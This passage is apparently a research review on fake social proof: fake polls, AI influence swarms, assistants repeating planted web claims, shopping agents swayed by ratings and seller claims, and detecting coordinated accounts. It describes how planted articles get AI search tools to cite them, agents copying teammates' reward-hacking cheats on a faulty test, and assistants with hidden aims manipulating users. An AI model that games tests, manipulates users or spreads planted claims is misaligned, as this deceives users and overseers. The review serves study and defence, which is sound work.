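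In a second, larger case, Wedgewood Polls began publishing in June and admitted on 20 October that it had no real data for the vast majority of its surveys. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that several major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had used its numbers. One of them later removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. Wedgewood made the admission after another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, examined its raw data and questioned it. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that Wedgewood, like Median Strategies, called its work an experiment, meant to expose the polling industry's "vulnerabilities".

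A fake poll gains some of the credibility of real polls when an aggregator includes it. If nine real polls show a tie and a fake tenth poll shows one candidate 20 points ahead, a simple average shows that candidate ahead by two. Someone who reads only the average won't notice anything odd. The effect is strongest in races with few polls, just as a single fake review matters most for a product with few reviews.

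Nobody knows whether these polls changed any votes. Rothschild writes that the Wisconsin poll reinforced a wider belief, which other information also supported, that Hong was the clear favourite. A large lead could attract voters who like to back a winner or donors who want influence, but it could also persuade a candidate's supporters that they needn't vote. Hong's defeat is consistent with either effect, or with no effect. Rothschild notes that people also have a financial motive to fake polls, because anyone who can move expectations about an election can profit from betting on it in prediction markets.

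A survey can also mislead when real people answer it. Meta removed a network linked to ANO Dialog, a Russian organisation founded by Moscow's city government. The network ran surveys with emotive, leading questions and advertised the answers as statistics. In Moldova, it presented the surveys as the work of a made-up research institute. Unlike Median Strategies, the network could point to real respondents, which makes the deception harder to expose.

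### Whether AI swarms exist yet

The most serious warnings concern campaigns that would need hardly any human supervision. In an earlier 2026 paper, Schroeder and a different group of colleagues argued that malicious "AI swarms" would do much more than older bot networks. Thousands of artificial accounts could join online communities, remember earlier conversations, learn which messages work and imitate a whole community of people who agree.

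In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They define a swarm as several agents that have lasting identities or roles, coordinate, adapt to what happens and divide the work among themselves. By that definition, an office that uses AI to write posts is not a swarm, and neither is a set of invented personas under central control. Swarms that revise their own goals remain speculative.

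This statement came a month after the Times described agents handling every stage of a campaign, but the two are compatible. The campaigns in the Times involved many agents, fake identities and some coordination. The reports do not establish that the agents learned from users' reactions or divided up the work without instructions. IntelEye's effort, with about 1,000 working accounts and little success, was far from a self-sustaining artificial community. The reports do show that some of the components Schroeder and colleagues warned about are already in use outside the laboratory.

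Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that mix people and AI to come first. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI would supply volume, translation and consistent personas. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of roughly this kind, in which a network from China used ChatGPT accounts while posing as participants in the American debate about new data centres. OpenAI named it "Data Center Bandwagon" and banned the accounts.

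Even a convincing fake crowd may not change people's minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they affect public opinion remains an open question. The best-known evidence comes from before the AI era. In 2023, Eady and colleagues linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the posts by Russian trolls that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. They found no measurable relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The study did not randomise who saw the posts, and it covered only human writers on a single platform, so a better-targeted campaign might have more effect.

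Measuring people's own opinions could also miss the effect that matters most for social proof, a change in what they think others believe. A user who reads fifty invented comments in favour of a policy may keep her own view of it but conclude that most people disagree with her. She might then say less in public, which would make her side look even smaller. Schroeder and colleagues warn of a related danger, that journalists, election monitors and officials may treat social media as a measure of public opinion. A fake consensus could then reach people who never go online. This matters particularly in Africa, where about 36% of people used the internet in 2025 and a survey of 38 countries found that radio was the most common source of news.

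### What a simulated campaign can show

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm on a real platform, so some simulate one. *IO Factory* fills an artificial social network with AI-driven "civilians" and adds "operators" who pursue a campaign with help from a hidden manager. In the main tests, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 civilians. Olejnik and colleagues ran each test 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators.

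Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges how relevant and persuasive it is and in which direction it pushes the attitude. A fixed rule then changes the score by the product of several numbers, including the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source and a rate the researchers set in advance. Seeing the same post again changes the score less.

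Trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more with the operators than without them. Two other campaigns, which ran together, raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. These differences were statistically significant, so the simulation produces them consistently, but Olejnik and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean real people would respond in the same way. The simulation's rule requires civilians to shift their opinions when they see a post that the judge classifies as relevant and persuasive, and a higher preset rate would have made the shifts larger. Operators also made up one in eleven accounts, a much larger share than most real campaigns could achieve.

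The rule also has no term for how many different accounts agree. If ten operators make the same point in ten posts, the posts affect a civilian as ten separate messages. The apparent consensus adds no force, and there is no discount of the kind a suspicious reader would apply. *IO Factory* therefore simulates many persuaders, but its rule for changing attitudes does not include social proof itself.

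Simulations are more useful for studying how a campaign works. Because *IO Factory* records every step, a researcher can trace a change in attitudes back to the posts that caused it, or test whether a different feed would have kept civilians from seeing them. In the joint campaign, attitudes to Russia and to eating insects moved by the same amount, but civilians posted about Russia nearly three times as often. Someone who judged the campaign by what civilians discussed would have missed the change in attitudes to eating insects.

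*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) examines how agents in a simulated campaign learn to act together. In one version, the agents shared a goal but did not know who their allies were. In a second, they knew their allies, and in a third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on a plan. Agents that only knew their allies coordinated almost as closely as those that also planned together. An operator may therefore need to give agents little more than a goal and a list of allies, though the simulation does not show whether such a campaign would persuade anybody.

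The experiments with planted votes and Kickstarter donations remain a better guide to how real people respond, because researchers assigned the votes and donations at random on working websites. But those experiments tested only one or a few signals at a time, and none tested fake supporters who could converse with the people they were meant to influence.

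## When assistants believe faked signals and pass them on

A shopper who asks an assistant about a product may never see the reviews its answer is based on. If the seller paid for some of them, she depends on the assistant to notice.

### From a planted post to "users report"

Suppose a forum thread about a health insurance plan has 30 genuine posts, nine of which complain about refused claims. Over one weekend, the insurer pays for 12 more posts from new accounts, all praising how quickly it settles claims, and for enough up-votes to put four of them in the top five. A woman choosing a plan asks her assistant what members think of it. The assistant searches the web, reads the top five posts in the thread, and replies that users report quick payment.

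By then she can no longer see several warning signs. The search tool kept only the top posts, which excluded the complaints. The summary omitted the dates, which would have shown that the praise arrived in one weekend. It also omitted who wrote the posts, so she can't see that their accounts were only days old. It didn't include a count either, so "users" could mean four people or four thousand. Someone reading the thread could have seen these signs, though they might still have missed them.

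In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) measured similar losses in Reddit Answers, a search feature that turns Reddit discussions into a single answer with quotations and links. They asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the answers with the full threads. It strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use comments that were formal or told people what to do than accounts of personal experience. When it rewrote the comments it had chosen, it removed most uses of "I" and "my", so one person's story could read like general advice.

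Each question came from a real Reddit post, and the system found that post more often if it had a high score. In the larger communities, a post with ten times the score of another had about 64% higher odds of being retrieved. Good posts also attract votes, so the audit can't show that votes alone made the difference. But if a system relies on votes, bought votes will work as well as real ones.

The answers also made it unclear whose opinions they reported. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and fewer than a fifth of the posts came from the community where someone originally asked the question.

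### Planted claims that assistants repeated

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had invented. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write and that within a day Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating its claim. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says he ran the test after a tip that a blog post could be enough to do this.

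Companies had found more profitable uses for the same weakness. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that a company could publish an article, even on its own site, ranking itself the best in its field, and AI Overviews would repeat the claim.

Google now lists attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine as spam. It extended its existing rules to cover them on 15 May 2026 and can demote or remove offending pages, according to *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole*, a blog post by the marketing company SEO Sherpa. A planted page can still mislead users until Google catches it.

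*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI search services more systematically. In April 2026, a month before Google's change, the researchers published 27 articles on nine sites where ordinary users can post. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion on an existing subject and an invented product. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise its content in later answers.

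Within a week, eight of the ten services had cited an article about the invented concept. Only three had cited one about the opinion, and only three had cited one about the product. The table shows what happened after a service first cited an article.

| Subject of the planted articles | Later answers citing them | Later answers repeating their distinctive content |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
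| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

A planted article is therefore most effective when nobody else has written on the topic. Over the whole week, including the days before any answer cited one, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated its distinctive content.

Where posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. In tests on little-discussed subjects, one article on a site that a service already often cited had more effect than 20 on sites it seldom cited, so when an assistant reports what "people say", it may be relying on a single page. A self-hosted blog with 40 posts went uncited for a week. Germain's own site did better, perhaps because it was already well established.

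Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm put 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited them within the hour. This was a single purchase, so it can't show how often such promotion succeeds.

Assistants can also send shoppers to fraudulent sellers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Landymore does not say whether fake reviews played any part.

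### How models respond to a majority

An assistant may also give a majority too much weight when it can see how many people agree. Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Has the Final Say?*, asked GPT-4o which of two applicants would make the better long-haul pilot. They then told it that all eight other members of its group preferred the other applicant, and asked for a final choice. GPT-4o switched in 1,134 of 1,135 runs. When only one other person disagreed, it switched in 40.2% of runs. When it had no information about others' opinions, it switched in about 1%.

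Those rates are close to what probability theory supports, even if they seem too deferential. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and learns that eight equally good advisers, who judged independently, all disagree with it. It should then be more than 99% sure that it is wrong. If only one equally good adviser disagrees, the odds are even, so switching half the time would be reasonable.

GPT-4o had no evidence that the eight people were accurate or had judged independently, yet it went along with them even on an applicant it otherwise chose at least 99% of the time. Eight planted reviews could have the same effect if a model treats them as eight separate judgements.

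Arlinghaus and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o switched when faced with a single opponent mainly because its training rewards agreeableness. They base this partly on the model's own ratings of why it conformed, which are weak evidence. They also recommend asking a model for its assessment before showing it other people's opinions. In their experiment, GPT-4o had already given its assessment and switched anyway, so this step would let a user see the change but not prevent it.

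Claims about what others do can also make models more likely to break their own rules, according to research summarised in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026). Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is it my preference?* that social media posts can corrupt an agent's memory of what its user wants.

### Ratings, review counts and bestseller labels

When an AI agent shops for its user, social cues directly affect what it buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked three models to each buy one of eight products on a mock shopping page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges.

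The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The figures for doubling the number of reviews follow from the study's published estimates.

| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
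| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", but fake reviews carry no such label. If a product has 100 genuine reviews averaging 4.3 stars, 17 fake five-star reviews raise its average to 4.4. At the rate in the table, that would roughly double the chance that GPT-4.1 chooses it.

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more an agent would pay for a product because of a claim in the seller's description. They offered models two products with the same rating, number of ratings and specifications, added a claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, calling headphones the number one bestseller, "chosen by over 100,000 customers", was worth 21.4% of the price, or about $28 on a $130 pair. The same claim with 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%. "A popular choice" and "Chosen by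 over 1,000 customers" were worth about 1%, no more than a neutral sentence.

Claude Sonnet would pay only 8.0% more for the strongest claim. These figures also depend on how price-sensitive a model is, so they can't be used to rank models by gullibility. But both models gave some weight to a claim that only the seller vouched for, and a dishonest seller can write 100,000 as easily as 1,000.

People respond to such claims too, but agents may respond more strongly. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. Fourteen of the models were 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating. For people the difference was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

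Choosing the better-rated of two similar products is sensible if the ratings are honest, so the models did not necessarily choose badly. But a seller who faked the ratings would have swayed most of the models and few of the people in the experiment, who differed in what they wanted.

The researchers also added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to some listings. The ten messages included expert recommendations, special offers and claims about other customers. On average, they moved people by 9.9 points. Eight of the 17 models moved more than that, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 37 points, and nine moved less. The models became more responsive when the two products had the same rating and price, but nobody tested people under those conditions. The evidence that agents are easier to sway than people is therefore much stronger for ratings than for these messages.

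Users can change this behaviour with an instruction. When the prompt said that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of such recommendations nearly vanished. When told that the user cared little about other customers' opinions, agents relied less on ratings and more on price. But agents given such instructions tended to ignore the cue almost entirely, so they would also disregard honest ratings.

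### Agents that copy one another

The crowd an agent sees may also be made up of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could report the fault or, against the instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

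When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of this effect probably has causes other than social proof. An automatic check applied the "accepted" label, so agents also learned from it what cheating would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after learning only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The teammate's code also showed agents how to cheat. In one experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate made no difference.

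Other results suggest that teammates' behaviour itself influenced the agents. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 did so when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Cheating also spread without any labels in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. On one problem, a single planted cheater was enough for 11% of agents to cheat in the next round and 30% three rounds later. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

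Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks down to 12%, but they worked much less well once the record showed a cheat as accepted. In those teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs. All the tasks involved programming, so it is unclear whether shopping agents would copy one another's purchases as readily.

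### Whether an assistant makes its user safer

An assistant can read hundreds of reviews in the time a person takes to read ten, and it can check other sources for a supposed championship. The British experiment with a mock shopping site showed that people who read reviews for themselves are also easy to fool. A fair test would give people and assistants the same mix of real and fake reviews and compare what they bought. The comparison by Cherep and colleagues comes closest, but it did not test whether either group could spot a fake.

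Current models differ widely in how well they protect users. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time across 6,156 shopping trips, but that Claude Opus never did.

Checking more sources helps only if they are independent. *ANTIDOTE* (2026), which proposes a defence for recommendation agents, notes that repeated reviews can distort an agent's ranking even when they add no new information about the product. In an example from *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), an agent running on the model Kimi-K3 searched twice for the best portable power station and read several planted pages that supported one another. It ranked the planted product first, although that product did not lead on any of the four main buying criteria. The second search made the report look more thorough but did not make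 it more accurate.

An assistant can be a more attractive target than a person even if it is harder to fool. Suppose a set of fake reviews would fool 20% of people who read them directly, but has only a 10% chance of fooling an assistant with a million users. On average, the assistant halves the number of people misled. But a seller who fools it reaches all million users, and can check whether the attempt worked by asking it a question. With ten independent attempts, the seller would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

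People who ask one assistant the same question don't always get answers based on the same sources. When Goyal and colleagues repeated a question, Reddit Answers used exactly the same posts 42% of the time for questions from large communities and 25% for those from small ones. Different AI search services share only about a third of their 20 most-cited sites, by a rough calculation from the overlap that Liu and colleagues report. A second assistant may therefore find complaints that the first one missed, but it can also find another copy of the same planted claim.

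## Detecting false social proof and manipulative use of it

Assistants would pass on fewer fake opinions if platforms removed them sooner. These opinions have to appear in public to influence anyone, so they can be found by searching large amounts of public data for patterns. When an assistant misleads a user about what other people do, the only evidence may be in that user's private conversation, so detecting the problem may require access to that conversation.

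### Single posts and whole accounts

It is hard to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a short post. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people judging who wrote tweets were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from an unmodified model, and 53.9% when they came from a model with further training on social media text. Detection software could identify some unmodified models' tweets perfectly under ideal conditions, but its accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points for the most evasive of the retrained models.

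Longer samples are easier to classify. In *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) compared nine open models with human writers on three social media platforms and could tell even the best-calibrated models from people. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* cites tests in which most public AI-text detectors were only about 50% to 70% accurate, and studies in which a statistical analysis of writing style was almost perfectly accurate. A slight difference in style can be obvious across thousands of posts but too small to show whether a person or an AI wrote any one of them.

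Judging an account by many of its posts can be more reliable than judging it by one. Suppose a detector classifies single posts correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent. Taking the majority result across 51 posts from one account would then be right about 93% of the time. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this idea. It runs two AI-text detectors on all of a user's tweets, then summarises the scores by their average, spread, extremes and the share above a threshold. The gain is smaller when errors have a common cause, such as a person's stiff, formal English, which a detector may mistake for AI text in every post.

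People who talk to an AI account often can't identify it either. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, secretly added AI agents to teams working by text chat. The 786 participants did no better than chance in 1,572 judgements about whether their teammates were human or AI. They relied on signs such as quick or fluent replies, which had little to do with who was human. The conversations did contain reliable differences, and software trained to find them was highly accurate.

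People did somewhat better in other experiments. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases, and many said that the AI participants agreed with one another too much. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI from human participants with 72% accuracy, perhaps because the AI agents wrote much longer messages, but only 17 people took part. AI models given the same task were right 47% of the time, so a general chatbot can't replace software built for the purpose.

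People also see AI accounts where there are none. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of participants in groups without any AI believed that someone in their group was an AI. Such suspicion can give people a false picture of public opinion by leading them to dismiss real supporters as fake. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, a claim went viral that bots supporting parties and movements such as the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

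### Accounts that act together

The accounts in a campaign have to promote the same message, even if each has a believable style and history. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, published in 2022, found similar signs of coordination in campaigns on several continents. It explains these signs partly by motive, since people paid to pose as supporters don't care about the cause and so put little effort into making their accounts distinct.

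AI makes similar wording a less reliable sign of coordination, because a model can easily vary its style. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found in *Lost in Transformation* that simple measures of text similarity no longer detect campaigns whose posts would once have resembled each other. Investigators can still look for accounts that act alike. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes how they list accounts and their actions, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, then connect accounts that performed the same action. Actions that are common across the platform count for less, so two accounts that share an obscure web page will be more closely connected than two that share a front-page news story.

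*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of coordination on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents: identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered variants of a name, and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs, but only 20 showed three or more. One pair was active together in 61 of 64 periods. One person may have run both, but two agents on the same timer would also match. Replying to oneself is an even weaker sign of coordination.

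In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tried to separate coordination from coincidence. For each pair of accounts, they measured how close together in time the two had acted on the same item, such as a link or a post. They then generated 100 random versions of the timing to see how often accounts behaving independently would act at least as closely together. The resulting p-value is low when the pair's timing is hard to explain by chance. A coordinated group shows up as a block of pairs with unusually low p-values.

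Small groups are harder to find. In this method, a pair's score is −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. If a coordinated group makes up a small part of the accounts under study, a standard test can detect it once the average score inside the group exceeds roughly

√n / (k − 1)

where n is the total number of accounts and k is the number in the group. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 1, which corresponds to a median p-value of about 0.25. A group of 20 needs about 5.3, or a median p-value of about 0.01, so its timing has to be much more suspicious before the group stands out.

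In theory, coordinated groups are easier to detect when several kinds of action are combined. If a group coordinates equally strongly in four independent ways, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, the signal needed in each is half as large as it would be for one alone. Iannucci and colleagues found less benefit in data from 26 known influence operations. Different parts of an operation tended to coordinate in different ways, and most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of action. Every operation that was easy to detect by combining them was already easy to detect from one kind alone.

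Iannucci and colleagues' most important warning is that tightly connected groups exist in almost any data, so methods that search for them can mislead. Each of their datasets covered one operation and one kind of action. In one version of the analysis, the signal was theoretically too weak to detect in 51 of the datasets. The software still found a group significantly denser than chance in 47 of those 51, but these groups typically contained almost none of the operation's accounts. Fans who react to the same news at the same time can also look like a campaign. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues in which apparent coordination between states was no longer statistically supported after it was compared with ordinary accounts.

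It is also unclear what should count as coincidence. If investigators allow only for the period in which each account was active, 81% of the datasets appear easy to analyse, but only 36% do if they instead allow for bursts of interest in popular items. With the stricter assumption, investigators wrongly accuse fewer people but can also dismiss a real campaign as coincidence. The simple assumption worked best for identifying the known operations, perhaps because platforms had caught the accounts that made no effort to hide their timing. A campaign run by AI agents could spread its posts over plausible hours, which would make it harder to find than these results suggest.

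### Adding up weak signs across a campaign

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, PLOS One, November 2026) combines text detection with a search for patterns across accounts. Christian Grimme, who also co-wrote the earlier work on text similarity, used GPT to write artificial messages and mixed them into streams of real posts. RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, did best of the detectors he tested on these streams. He then added up its scores for individual messages by user, period and topic. A single suspicious post about a candidate is weak evidence of a campaign, but a sudden cluster of them from a few accounts on a new topic may indicate one.

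The method recovered clear patterns from campaigns that Grimme had inserted himself. He then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The first result is stronger because he knew which messages were artificial. The amount of AI content in the election posts is an estimate that depends on the detector. A change in how people wrote or what they discussed could produce a false increase, though a constant rate of false alarms wouldn't.

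The artificial messages also came from one family of models, so the detector may do worse on text from others. AI-written posts can also express sincere opinions. If a group of volunteers used a chatbot to polish their posts about the same debate, they would produce the kind of cluster the method looks for. Investigators can use the method to decide where to look, but they still need evidence about who controls the accounts. Researchers quoted by the Weizenbaum Institute suggest that a large campaign with elaborate content and a sophisticated disguise probably has a well-funded backer.

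### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Suppose 1% of a platform's accounts are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of fake accounts and 95% of genuine ones. Out of a million accounts, 10,000 are fake, and the detector flags 9,500 of them. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine accounts. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged accounts, or about 16%, are fake.

The detector has some use, since a flagged account is 16 times as likely to be fake as an average one. But a platform that deleted every flagged account would remove five real accounts for each fake one. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, advises caution about studies that report accuracy above 98%. Even with 98% accuracy, only a third of the flagged accounts in this example would be fake.

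Linked accounts provide more evidence. Suppose investigators find groups of accounts that always share the same obscure links, and that each group is either entirely fake or entirely genuine. If 1% of the groups are fake, the odds against a group being fake start at 99 to 1. If the detector flags 95% of fake accounts and 5% of genuine ones, and its errors are independent, each flagged account multiplies the odds that its group is fake by 19. The chance that the group is fake is then 16% after one flagged account, 78% after two, and about 99% after three.

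This works much less well if a group's members share whatever confuses the detector. Suppose that in 2% of genuine groups, all the members use a translation tool that makes the detector flag them. The overall rate of false alarms is still 5%. But if two accounts are flagged, the chance that the group is fake is now only 30%, and a third flag doesn't raise it. Investigators therefore need different kinds of evidence, such as when the accounts were created or who paid for their adverts, as well as more flags from one detector.

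The same arithmetic applies to reports from users. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The network had 80 accounts for bots and 225 for people, though only 86 of the latter took an active part. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. At the end of each day, participants named any accounts they suspected of being bots.

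Bots made up 26% of all accounts, but 47% of those with one report, 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four (only seven accounts). If only 1% of accounts had been bots, and reports had been equally informative, those shares would have been about 2%, 5% and 15%. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants didn't improve over the five days, and they never learned whether their reports were correct.

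La Gatta and colleagues compared these reports with bot-detection software that was new to the platform. When they gave more weight to reports from the more accurate participants, 67% of the accounts identified as bots were bots. The best detector reached 56%, only slightly above the 51% for a detector that called every account a bot. About half of the accounts in that comparison must therefore have been bots, far more than on a real platform. People and software mostly identified different bots, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

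A detector may also make more mistakes on one side of a debate than on the other. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of discussions on Telegram, checks for this. It sets each detector to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, then counts how many ordinary channels the detector wrongly flags on each political side. If a detector flags one side's channels more often, removing them would itself distort the apparent balance of opinion.

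Platforms' own removal figures aren't enough to measure how well detection works. Meta's totals for the networks it removed in 2026, for example, leave out both the campaigns it missed and the genuine accounts it removed by mistake. A platform could estimate how much it misses by planting harmless test accounts and counting how many its systems catch.

### Manipulation in private conversations

None of these methods would find an assistant that misleads one user about what other people choose. The woman who asks about health insurance sees only her own answer, so she can't know whether the assistant tells other people that most members prefer a different plan, or whether its answer would change if another insurer paid the commission. The company has the conversations, but outsiders usually don't. Publishing them would invade people's privacy, because users discuss their health, money and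 relationships with assistants, and may mention friends who never agreed to appear in a transcript.

An investigator who does get access could use software to label persuasive techniques, as in the audit of spontaneous persuasion in everyday conversations. The labels would describe what an assistant wrote but not whether it affected anyone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely what an assistant writes is related to its effect on people. The 1,035 participants in the US and UK each chose an everyday question and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For example, the belief for "Should I start investing?" was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the belief again.

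The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the assistant. Two had a hidden harmful aim, such as selling something or making the user dependent on the assistant. Two had a hidden aim meant to be good for people, and two had no hidden aim. One version in each pair also used the participant's personal profile. The assistants with hidden aims received manipulative tactics chosen at random from a list that includes appeals to popularity and warnings about falling behind one's peers.

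Beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, and the harmful aims roughly doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

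Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating. Without personal details about the participants, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across the four models. Adding the participant's profile made little consistent difference. But the comparison with the technique detectors is not quite fair, because the predicting models also saw the person's initial rating. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up, so the initial rating alone helps predict the change.

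The predictions are also too inaccurate for judging a single conversation. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, missed the final rating by 14.3 points on average. Assuming that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and two of the models did slightly worse than that. A company might use the predictions to choose which of a million conversations to examine first, but they wouldn't show that any particular user had been misled.

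A change of belief is not evidence of manipulation. A user who learns that 72% of similar staff chose a plan may change her mind for a good reason, and a dishonest remark may not change her mind at all. Labelling techniques is also difficult, since two trained annotators in the study gave the same label to only 55.1% of the messages they checked. Investigators need to measure belief change, label the techniques used and separately check whether the assistant's claims were true. The study used low-stakes topics and relied mainly on one model as the persuader. It measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so it can't show how long the changes last. Its main results combine all the tactics and don't isolate social proof.

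### An audit of claims about other people

Auditors can often check the claims about other people that social proof relies on. An audit could combine three tests, using invented users to avoid exposing real people's conversations.

An auditor can test whether sponsorship affects an assistant's claims about what most people prefer by asking the same question many times and changing only which insurer sponsors the assistant. The auditor has to repeat the question because the answers vary even with the same sponsor. If the assistant says that most people prefer plan A in 60% of conversations when A's insurer pays and in 40% when B's does, about 100 conversations with each sponsor would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50%, the auditor would need about 1,600 with each. This test is far cheaper than a trial with human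 participants because it measures what the assistant writes, not how people respond. Outsiders usually can't change the sponsor, so the test needs the company's cooperation or a regulator with the power to require it.

An auditor can detect false social proof by collecting every statement the assistant makes about what others do or think, from "72% of staff" to "many people find", and looking for the count behind each one. Some claims will match their source, some will exaggerate it, and some will have no source. The auditor should also read the rest of each source to see whether the assistant reported a true figure but left out facts that weigh against its recommendation. Only someone with access to a company's customer data can check claims based on that data.

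An auditor can compare the friends an assistant names with those it could have named. The auditor gives each invented user a list of 200 friends, six of whom have bought the product. Three of the six are satisfied and three have cancelled. If the assistant names three of the six at random, all three will be satisfied customers in one case out of 20. If that happens for eight of 20 users, the assistant is almost certainly selecting satisfied customers.

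An assistant may have a good reason for naming only some of the user's friends, such as choosing those who are closest to the user or whose circumstances are most similar. The auditor can test this by combining the first and third tests. If the assistant names satisfied customers of A when A's insurer pays, and people who cancelled A when B's insurer pays, relevance to the user doesn't explain the choice. The auditor can also make the satisfied customers distant friends instead of close ones, and see whether the assistant still names them.

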